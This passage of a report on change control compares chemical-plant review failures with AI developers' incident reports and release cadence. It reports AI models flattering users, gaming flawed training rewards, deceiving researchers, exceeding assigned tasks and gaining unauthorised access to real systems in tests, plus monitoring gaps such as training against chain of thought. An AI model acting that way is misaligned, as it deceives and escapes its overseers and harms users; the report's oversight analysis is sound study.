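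Researchers also depend on the wording of the original reports. Fyffe, Krahn and colleagues (2014), in *Safety Culture Lessons Learned from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board Incident Investigations*, point out that the CSB's teams and terminology vary from one accident to the next. They coded the full text of 74 reports and found safety-culture problems in 41, most of which had not used that term. A full-text search for change control might turn up extra cases in the same way. For instance, one of the three key issues in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) is the implementation of "process safety management systems", a heading broad enough to cover change control along with everything else in the OSHA rule. Such cases are even harder to find in short reports. Al-Douri and colleagues worked from summaries of accidents that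 the CSB had decided not to investigate fully. Such a summary can record that a pipe corroded even if nobody asked whether a change to the process had sped up the corrosion.

About a third seems a fair estimate for the severe American accidents that the CSB investigates, though Baybutt warns that his percentages may be too low. A researcher could probably get to "most" only by counting every accident that followed a relevant change. The claim might then be true, but it would give no reason to think that better reviews could have prevented those accidents, because almost everything in an old plant has changed at some point.

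### What inspectors cite

Management of change ranks higher among regulatory violations. Wang and colleagues collected OSHA's citations of chemical manufacturers from 2010 to August 2020, of which 3,020 fell under the process-safety rule. Management of change accounted for 224 of these, or about 7%. It ranked fifth, after mechanical integrity (615), process safety information (594), process hazard analysis (542) and operating procedures (521).

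Wang and colleagues found that management of change ranked fifth among citations but was not among the leading causes of accidents. The rankings differ because an inspector can cite an employer only for breaking a particular requirement, and the researchers could not match "design" or "human factors" to any of the commonly cited standards. Without those two, the other categories rank higher among citations. Among the 136 process-safety citations in cases involving fatalities, training replaced management of change in the top five, but with only 11 citations for training, this may be chance.

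OSHA inspected refineries more thoroughly, in a special programme that ran from 2007 to 2011 after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Earlier process-safety inspections had mostly followed an accident, a complaint or a referral, so they gave a skewed picture of normal practice. The programme targeted all US refineries, and a typical inspection took about 1,000 hours. According to the results reproduced by Laughland, inspectors issued 92 citations for management of change, 9% of the total, which again ranked it fifth. They found an average of 11.2 violations per inspection, of which about one concerned management of change, though some refineries may have had several and others none.

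Of the 92 citations, 39 were for failing to establish or implement a change procedure, which includes cases where a refinery had a written procedure but its staff ignored it. The rule had been in force for 15 years when the programme began. The average penalty was $6,859 per violation, which is very little for a refinery.

The 92 citations probably understate the problem. Inspectors issued another 37, which OSHA counted under process safety information, for missing or incorrect piping and instrumentation diagrams, the working drawings of the plant. When a drawing no longer matches the equipment, one likely explanation is that somebody changed the plant and either skipped the review or never finished the follow-up.

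Citation counts cannot give a failure rate because they omit the number of changes inspected. Ninety-two violations would be alarming in a sample of 200 changes but rather reassuring in one of 20,000. The citations do show that inspectors who spent enough time on site kept finding refineries without a working change procedure long after the law required one.

### What a consultant's site audits found

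Laughland also describes audits and gap analyses at five sites: a British gas terminal, a European refinery, a British power station, a chemical plant in the Middle East, and a British major-hazard site that had recently had a serious safety incident without a release. A gap analysis compares a company's procedures with good practice. Laughland works for ABB Consulting, which carried out the work and sells such services, so it had some incentive to find things to improve. The sites had all asked for help, two after an insurer raised concerns, one after its incident, and two on their own initiative, so they are not a random sample.

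Even so, several specific findings recur. Sites lacked a clear definition of a change, especially for changes in staff or organisation. They gave people little guidance on when a change needed a full hazard study. Many could not reliably track changes and their follow-up actions. The refinery needed a time limit for temporary changes, a formal way to close a change and defined arrangements for emergencies. At the Middle Eastern plant, ABB recommended a routine review of all open changes, to stop temporary ones from running past their end date and unapproved ones from going ahead. The power station was advised to tour the plant and audit work orders to check that staff were following the procedure, which is the advice most relevant to unrecorded changes.

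ABB recommended more frequent audits at the British major-hazard site because the site processed changes so quickly. Laughland does not give the rate of change or the old and new audit intervals, so the case can't be used to calculate an interval for other sites. It is still a useful precedent because it ties the frequency of audits to the number of changes, whereas the OSHA rule sets the same three-year limit for a plant that makes ten changes a year and one that makes a thousand. There would be a strong case for giving the same advice to a frontier AI developer that changes its models or safeguards every week.

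Laughland's interviews suggest why a high rate of change is hard to handle. Staff complained that every change, however small, needed signatures from several departments, and said they "just want to get the job done". Paper forms got lost between offices. Some companies had added signatories over the years to make up for the loss of experienced staff, which made approval even slower. Laughland worries that people will bypass a procedure they see as bureaucratic, and suggests a short form for minor changes. That would probably help, but it makes it more important to screen changes correctly.

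Almost all the findings are about how the procedures were designed, so a site could correct every one of its findings and still approve dangerous changes. Laughland does not report how many individual changes the auditors sampled, or how many of those had a late, poor or missing review.

### Do good audit results mean fewer accidents?

Serious accidents are rare, so a company can't learn much about its change reviews by waiting for one. Many companies instead use leading indicators, which the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, describe as forward-looking measures of the work that prevents incidents. For change control, a company might count temporary changes past their expiry date or overdue follow-up actions. Laughland mentions one company whose indicator for failure to complete changes fell from 120 to zero in 2007. The number alone doesn't show whether staff finished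 the outstanding work or just closed the files.

The most detailed attempt at a measure is Keren (2003), in *Models for Multi-Strata Safety Performance Measurements in the Process Industry*, a dissertation that proposes an index of how well a site manages change. Keren asked six experts to compare factors two at a time and say how much more one mattered than the other, then used a standard mathematical method to turn the answers into weights that add up to one:

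- training, 0.234
- hazard identification, 0.230
- outcomes, 0.178
- scope of the programme, 0.160
- authorisation, 0.123
- audit, 0.074

"Outcomes" here means mistakes in handling changes, such as maintenance orders that staff should have treated as changes or work that went ahead without proper authorisation, and does not include accidents. The low weight for audit is a little misleading, since Keren relies on audits to find those mistakes. A site with weak audits would therefore tend to score better on outcomes than it should.

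The weights are expert opinion, and two of the six experts sat on Keren's dissertation committee. Keren had a reason for not using accident data. Other researchers had tried to correlate safety training with accident rates, Keren notes, but there were too few accidents and the data were too poor for valid results. Fyffe (2016), in *An Evaluation of Safety and Health Data*, used a similar method at nuclear chemical facilities, deriving indicators from accident reports and then testing them with expert reviewers and an existing risk model.

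None of these authors checked whether sites with worse audit results or more overdue changes went on to have more releases. The accident studies cannot answer that question, because they miss whatever the original investigations missed and leave out plants that had no accident. Baybutt found problems with audits in 13% of the 68 accidents, the lowest share for any of his 15 issues, but the true share could be much higher because a CSB team trying to explain an explosion has no particular need to judge the last three audits.

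A proper test would follow many sites over time. Researchers would audit each site in the same way, using a random sample of changes drawn from both work orders and change records, and would fix its score before anyone knew what happened next. They would then count later releases using a common definition. They would also need data on each site's age, size, hazards and number of changes, because a busy site will tend to have more overdue changes and more releases whether or not one leads to the other.

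The main obstacle is the number of sites needed. Suppose, for illustration, that sites with good audit results have a serious release once in 50 years on average, and sites with bad results once in 25. An 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 7.84 × (a + b) / (a − b)² years of operation from each group, where a and b are the yearly rates. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, that is about 1,200 years, or 240 sites in each group for five years. Small leaks would be much easier to study. If they happened once every two years at good sites and once a year at bad ones, about ten sites in each group would be enough over five years, assuming the sites were otherwise alike. But many small leaks come from worn seals and loose bolts, so a result for leaks might not hold for explosions.

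A site that records its changes honestly will have more overdue ones on file than a site that records hardly any, so the indicator could make the better site look worse. Audits can also affect the outcomes they are meant to predict. If managers correct everything the auditor finds, a bad result may lead to fewer accidental releases, and a researcher who did not know about the corrections would conclude that the audit had predicted nothing. The data would therefore have to include what each site did about its findings and when.

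## Incident reports from AI developers after model and prompt changes

The most detailed accounts of AI updates that went wrong come from the developers themselves. Usually no independent investigator like the CSB interviews staff and examines the logs, so each developer decides what to publish about its own mistakes. Several of these accounts are still surprisingly frank and include enough dates and test results to show where a change review failed.

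### GPT-4o: an update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, short explanation.

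OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that increased sycophancy. The update used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

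The update had gone through a fairly elaborate review. OpenAI ran automated tests and safety tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and then ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with everyone else's. The automated tests looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave explicitly discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured it. Managers released the update because they gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague unease.

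An auditor would have found plenty of records of the change, but the problem was what the reviewers had measured. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, such as people seeking help to cause harm. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. The A/B test was particularly badly suited to this change. The new reward signal had pushed the model towards answers that people like in the moment, and the test measured roughly the same thing, so a flattering model should do well on both. Staff at Condea Vista had taken similar reassurance from a thermometer in a stagnant pipe.

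In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) argues that the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results override the experts' judgment. That seems right for this launch, but it is hard to turn into a rule, because experienced testers may often feel that something is a little off, and a company that stopped every time would release very little. An auditor could at least ask to see the testers' comments and the reasons managers gave for going ahead.

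OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night staff edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI does not mention any review of the Sunday-night edit, which an industrial plant would class as an emergency change. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems such as deception block a release even when the evidence was only qualitative, and to announce subtle updates as well as large ones. It had said little about this update beforehand because it expected the effect to be small.

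A reward meant for one personality can also change a model's answers outside it. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained its models to be good at it. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward for that personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets that staff later checked. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. As these mentions increased in Nerdy answers during training, they increased at nearly the same relative rate in answers written without that personality.

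Staff first measured the habit after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, which did not seem alarming. They found the cause some months later, after launching GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction telling it not to mention the creatures. Nobody was hurt, but a reviewer who tested only the Nerdy setting would have missed the wider effect, just as an engineer who checks only a new pump can miss its effect on a shared vent. Models also learn from earlier models' answers, so withdrawing a faulty version does not always remove the fault from the next one.

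### Grok: changes outside the review process

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes a chatbot called Grok that answers posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited its system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic, according to a company statement quoted by Gizmodo. For a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when an account for a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) described.

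xAI called the edit unauthorised. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as admitting that somebody had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review, and it published its prompts online. It did not say what had happened to the people responsible, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

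xAI's prompt edit in May is the plainest example of a change with no review. It should also be one of the easiest to prevent, because a company can set its software to reject any prompt edit that a second person hasn't approved, while a plant has no similar way to block the installation of a pump. But The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident in February, so whatever it did after that did not prevent the May edit.

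In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI said that an update to other software at about 11 pm on 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Staff noticed the unwanted responses the next morning. xAI switched the chatbot off 16 hours after the update, at about 3 pm, so at least three hours seem to have passed after staff first noticed the problem. xAI then deleted the old code and restructured the system.

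The checks the developer had promised in May covered employees' edits to the prompt. If the July explanation is correct, nobody set out to edit the prompt, so a reviewer who looked only at prompt edits might have missed the change. A plant could have a similar accident if an out-of-date procedure was left in a control-room folder and somebody later reorganised the folders.

Musk gave a different explanation. According to Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but that there was too much "garbage" in the underlying model. He had announced a significant improvement to Grok on 4 July, three days before the software update. Both causes may have contributed. If the model was at fault, deleting old instructions would have fixed only part of the problem, and the review before the 4 July release would have mattered most.

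In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress asked xAI which checks it had put in place after May, whether the May and July updates had followed its usual process, and whether tests before the updates had shown any sign of trouble. An auditor would start with much the same questions but could insist on seeing the change records.

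### Changes to the software around Claude

A model's answers can get worse even if its parameters haven't changed. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, which each need their own adjustments but are supposed to give users equivalent answers. In August and early September 2025, three faults sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters into some answers and made the system pick lower-quality responses too often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

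One of three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and it got worse from 29 August, according to the company's status page, quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025). *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's own account, traces the increase to a change in how the company spread requests across its servers. That change was probably harmless in itself, and a reviewer who did not know about the existing fault would have had little reason to object. The operators at Flixborough were in a similar position when they let the pressure rise slightly. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the faults and said it was changing its internal processes, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

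Quality problems returned in spring 2026, this time mainly in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes and the testing behind each:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the screen seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly less intelligent answers and much shorter waits. Users disliked the trade, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.
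- On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Several human and automated code reviews had missed the bug, as had a range of tests. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. A broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

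Staff had seen the downside of reducing reasoning but misjudged how much users would mind, so this was hardly a failure of review. The memory bug is harder to classify because the reviewers did most of what could be expected of them. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it difficult to reproduce. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the code around it, the model found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

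The prompt line is the most useful case for an auditor. The broader tests seem to have taken no more than a few days, so Anthropic could probably have run them before the release. It has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and says it has built tools that make such changes easier to review and audit. An auditor could check the promise by listing every prompt edit since April 2026 and asking for the test results for each.

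The pace of change also made the problem harder to diagnose. The three changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, patchy decline, and at first Anthropic could not tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. When several changes overlap, a company may have to remove them one at a time to find the cause of a new problem, which it could usually guess if it made only one change a month.

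### Training errors that users could not see

Other errors are invisible to users. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If training rewards depend partly on this text, the model may learn to keep bad intentions out of it without giving them up. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from whatever assigns the rewards.

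Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error affected about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected customers. The same error had affected two models already on general release, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the models' reasoning. It judged that its errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but that the standard of rigour would be too low for more capable models.

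Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that this was at least the second such accident. An earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in a much smaller share of samples, less than 0.01%, and Anthropic had noticed it. Redwood thinks this discovery should have prompted a wider check.

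Redwood also suggests that someone reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about one in 4,000. For an error affecting 0.01% of episodes, the same check would catch it only about 1% of the time. The person reading the samples must also know that they should not contain reasoning, and Redwood suspects that Anthropic had not made this clear to everyone. For rare errors, Redwood proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning text and checks whether the reward changes.

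OpenAI made a similar mistake and found it by running a new automatic detector over past training runs. The affected scoring system had graded 1.5% of the answers for one released model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had substantial effects. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agreed and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. But the evidence would not have convinced a reader who assumed that OpenAI was reporting selectively. The reviewer had found crucial information missing from a draft, and OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions.

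Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the clearest account of review falling behind the pace of change. Reinforcement learning environments are tasks with automatic scoring, and a model can learn to cheat if the scoring has a loophole. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to a reviewer who often did not exist and adding excessive caveats to win a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic could do this because it had a checkpoint from before the model learned this behavior.

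By spring, Anthropic's staff were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. An automated check flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and problems arrived faster than people could fix them. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process, flagged more than 10% of the environments it had been using, and required each repaired one to be certified again before further training. Under the new process, reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed an automated warning as a false alarm and left a flawed environment in use too long.

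Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to three incidents it disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The immediate cause was that an outside evaluator's test setup had internet access by mistake. To test its suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments with known loopholes. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its confined test area and attack other systems. Neither the original version nor several public models behaved as badly. The experiment shows that flawed environments can produce this kind of behaviour, but it can't show that they contributed to the three incidents.

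### A filter that was off for eleven months

In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with filters that block help with making biological weapons. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talked to the models and rated their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the company's August 2026 risk report, explains that a software setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

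Anthropic later had a Claude model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but it now considers other undiscovered gaps more likely. Its February risk report had not covered these platforms, and the company has since corrected the report's overall risk rating from "very low" to "low".

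This closely resembles the Williams plant, where the sealed valve left the standby reboiler unprotected. A reviewer in May 2025 could have asked which routes to the model bypassed the new filter. An auditor working from the logs would have seen nothing wrong, because the setting had also turned off logging. The surest check is to send a harmless test request through every route and see whether the filter catches it.

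Anthropic has also added a safeguard that worked as intended but that it kept hidden. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, then dropped that policy a day later (Goldman, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the decision to hide the safeguard was what upset AI researchers. An auditor with access to Anthropic's internal records could presumably have found this change easily, but a user would have noticed only that the model was oddly bad at certain tasks.

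### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that testing stopped

Reviews sometimes stop a release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The new model looked like a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. But in internal tests it did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it had been given, according to a Wall Street Journal report (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

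In early 2025, OpenAI's tests for deception mostly served to track progress. After the GPT-4o update, the company promised to let such problems block a release, and 17 months later they helped to block one. That is reasonable evidence that the promise had some effect. However, this decision was easier than the one about GPT-4o because the testers had seen specific bad behaviour and the model was a prominent new release. A subtle update to an existing model may still get less attention.

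A release decision also doesn't cover how staff use a model before release. Anthropic has acknowledged that when it first deployed Mythos Preview internally, it was not aware of the level of risk the model posed. Auditors should therefore treat internal deployment as a change that needs its own review. Refused changes are also worth sampling, because if a company's reviewers have never refused one, its engineers may be very careful or its reviewers may be unable to refuse.

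### Types of failure and time to repair

Most of these cases fit the three kinds of review failure found in plant accidents, with some strain.

| Failure | Change | Time until reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Edit to Grok's prompt, May 2025 | A few hours |
| No review | Filters that missed the contractor platforms | 11 months |
| Late review | Training environments vetted after use | Unknown; the freeze lasted about a month |
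| Poor review | GPT-4o update | About 5 days |
| Poor review | Word limits in Claude Code's prompt | 4 days |
| Poor review | Reward for the Nerdy personality | About 4 months |
| Unclear | Software update to Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours |
| Unclear | Claude's memory bug | 15 days |
| Unclear | Claude's server faults, 2025 | Up to a month |
| Unclear | Reasoning visible to Anthropic's reward code | Found after two affected models were on release |

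The claim that the filters had no review is a guess. Anthropic may well have reviewed them carefully for ordinary customers and forgotten the contractors. It is also unclear what review preceded the visible reasoning, because several misconfigurations caused it and Anthropic has not described what checks each one went through.

Repair times depend largely on who could notice the problem. The millions of people who use these products complain quickly when a chatbot flatters them absurdly or praises Hitler. They take longer to identify an intermittent fault, and they cannot see a missing filter or a leak in the training process. This suggests that an auditor should spend relatively little time on changes users would notice and much more on safeguards and training, where an error can last until somebody inside the company looks for it.

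Most of the known harm was small. Users got bad advice, offensive posts or worse code, nothing comparable to the deaths at Flixborough. The unauthorised access to real computer systems was more serious, but changes to training were at most one contributing cause. OpenAI warned that sycophancy could affect people's mental health, and such harm is hard to count. These cases are therefore better evidence of how reviews fail than of how much damage a failed review can do.

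Anthropic appears in far more of these incident reports than any other company, which probably reflects its willingness to publish more than the quality of its reviews. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, was impressed by how many alarming things the company had voluntarily revealed, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst. Anthropic did leave something out. Before publishing, it asked one of its models to compare the draft with internal records, and the model objected that the company had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models behave as intended.

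## Measurements of how often AI models and safety rules change

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each launched a new general-purpose model about every three to four weeks. The common assumption that frontier models change monthly is therefore roughly right for launches, but it is probably a large underestimate for changes of all kinds, because launches are the changes developers most want people to notice and outsiders can't count most of the others.

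### Counting launches

Developers publish release notes, dated lists that mainly help programmers keep their software working. The count below draws on Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and *Changelog* (2026), Google's Gemini changelog (2026), and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). It includes every date on which a company launched at least one general-purpose model, including previews. It leaves out models for images, voice, robotics, biology and hacking; Google's separate Gemma family; and the later general release of models first launched as previews.

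| Developer | Launches | Dates | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Sonnet 4.6 (17 Feb), Mythos Preview (7 Apr), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 Jun), Sonnet 5 (30 Jun), Opus 5 (24 Jul), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Sonnet 5.5 (28 Sep), Haiku 5.5 (7 Oct), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 Nov) | 13 | 21 days |
| OpenAI, to 5 Nov | GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025), GPT-5.3-Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.3 Instant (3 Mar), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.4 mini (18 Mar), GPT-5.5 (spring), GPT-5.6 (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 Sep), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 Sep), GPT-6.1 Terra (26 Oct) | 11 | 22 to 27 days |
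| Google | Gemini 3 Flash (17 Dec 2025), 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), 3.1 Flash-Lite (3 Mar), 3.5 Flash (19 May), 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (21 Jul), 3.7 Flash (13 Aug), 3.8 Flash (2 Sep), Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct), Carbon (10 Nov), Hydrogen (12 Nov), Neon (18 Nov) | 11 | 26 days |

OpenAI's release notes leave out the launches of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so both had to be added to its row. 9to5Mac places the GPT-5.2 launch in December 2025. GPT-5.5 presumably launched between 18 March, when GPT-5.4 mini appeared, and 28 May, when OpenAI was already updating GPT-5.5. The median gap stays between 22 and 27 days wherever in that period the launch fell. Google's three November dates are when the models became generally available on its cloud platform, and some people may have had access earlier.

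The pace of launches varied a lot around the median. Google went eleven weeks without a launch in spring, then made three in nine days in November. Anthropic made five launches by the end of May and eight after that.

At its current rate, Anthropic would make about 39 launches in a three-year audit cycle. An auditor checking launches alone could examine every one instead of a sample. A launch is also the change most likely to get a full review beforehand and to leave extensive records.

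### Changes without a new name

Developers also change models without renaming them. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February, GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March and GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May, mostly to improve their tone and style. It also offers programmers "chat-latest", which is whatever version ChatGPT is using at the time. OpenAI replaced that version on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October.

Google redirects requests for old models to newer ones. On 8 October, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It made similar switches in January, March and May, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another notice about automatic routing on 1 December. A business that had tested 3.7 Flash could therefore end up running a different model without having changed anything itself. Its change procedure would not start unless someone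 there read Google's notice.

AI developers sometimes change their models by accident. On 10 January, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at two of its settings, and unintentionally shortened it at a third. It corrected the third on 4 February, 25 days later. On 25 September it repaired a fault that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. The same advice applies to safety tests, because a result obtained before a repair may not hold afterwards.

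The companies disclose far fewer changes to safeguards. Anthropic's notes for the year contain about half a dozen, counting new or altered filters, monitoring and access restrictions. On 9 June it put filters on Claude Fable 5's inputs and outputs, on 7 October it stopped some of its agents from opening web addresses that had not already appeared in the session, and on 3 November it extended its text watermark to three older models. OpenAI and Google have two or three each, depending on what counts. One of OpenAI's was monitoring for misaligned behaviour, introduced with GPT-6 Astra. The only explicit edit to a system prompt in any of these notes is OpenAI's change to GPT-5.2 Instant's personality on 22 January.

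These numbers are minimums, and for system prompts the true figure must be much higher. Anthropic's platform notes mostly cover products other than Claude Code, and they include none of the three changes that Anthropic later blamed for Claude Code's quality problems in spring 2026. The notes sometimes omit changes even to the products they cover. Anthropic recorded on 1 July that it had restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but there is no entry for the day it cut off access. A billing notice in September mentions a category of refused requests called "frontier_llm", but no earlier entry records when Anthropic introduced it.

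Outsiders can count almost none of the changes that AI developers make internally. Training produces a series of checkpoints, most of which are never released. Developers usually keep their training methods secret too, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports a rare exception. OpenAI said that other models had played a significant role in supervising GPT-6 Astra's training, which was a first for the company. That change seems to have deserved its own review, but the public heard about it at the launch, after training was over. Internal procedures are just as hard to see. Anthropic's month-long freeze on its training environments became public only because the company later chose to describe it.

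### How Zhu measured changes to safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are easier to study because developers publish them. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each developer had published about its revisions. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, with a median gap of 32 days. During those months, Anthropic's rules changed nearly as often as its models. Other developers revise much less often. OpenAI, for example, had issued only two versions of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and April 2025.

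Zhu wanted to know whether someone who read only the developer's account of a revision would learn what had changed. The account might be a list of changes, an announcement on the company's website or a redline, which is a marked-up copy showing every edit. Seven of the twelve developers had published at least two versions, giving 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs in full and left out, among others, Anthropic's five redlined pairs, because their edits were already marked.

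The study tracks commitments, meaning any statements in which the developer binds itself to do something, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted commitments that had no earlier version as additions. The total was 710 commitments. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording at the same strength did not count.

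Zhu then sorted each material change into one of three groups. A change is announced if a reader of the account would learn that this commitment, or a clearly identifiable group including it, had changed in this direction. It is partially announced if the account names the subject but leaves out the direction or the substance. For example, Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve, but its list of changes refers to "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader can't tell that the reviews became less frequent. A change is silent if an account exists but contains nothing that would lead a reader to the change.

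If A, P and S are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, the two versions of the silent revision rate are:

- strict rate = (S + P) / (A + P + S)
- lenient rate = S / (A + P + S)

Developers gave some account of eight of the traced pairs. These pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is therefore 252/392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 118/392, or 30%.

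The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no account of any revision. Zhu excludes them from both rates because there was nothing to compare the text with. These pairs contain another 88 material changes. Counting those changes as silent, which seems fair from a reader's point of view, would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

### One revision in detail

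OpenAI's move from the beta version of its Preparedness Framework to version 2 shows how the method works. Zhu traced 41 commitments from the beta. OpenAI had kept nine of them, strengthened two, and weakened or removed the other 30. It had also added ten, for a total of 42 material changes. OpenAI published a list of twelve changes with the new version. Based on this list and the accompanying announcement, Zhu judged 18 of the 42 changes to be announced, 14 partially announced and ten silent. The strict rate is (10 + 14)/42, or 57%, and the lenient rate is 10/42, or 24%.

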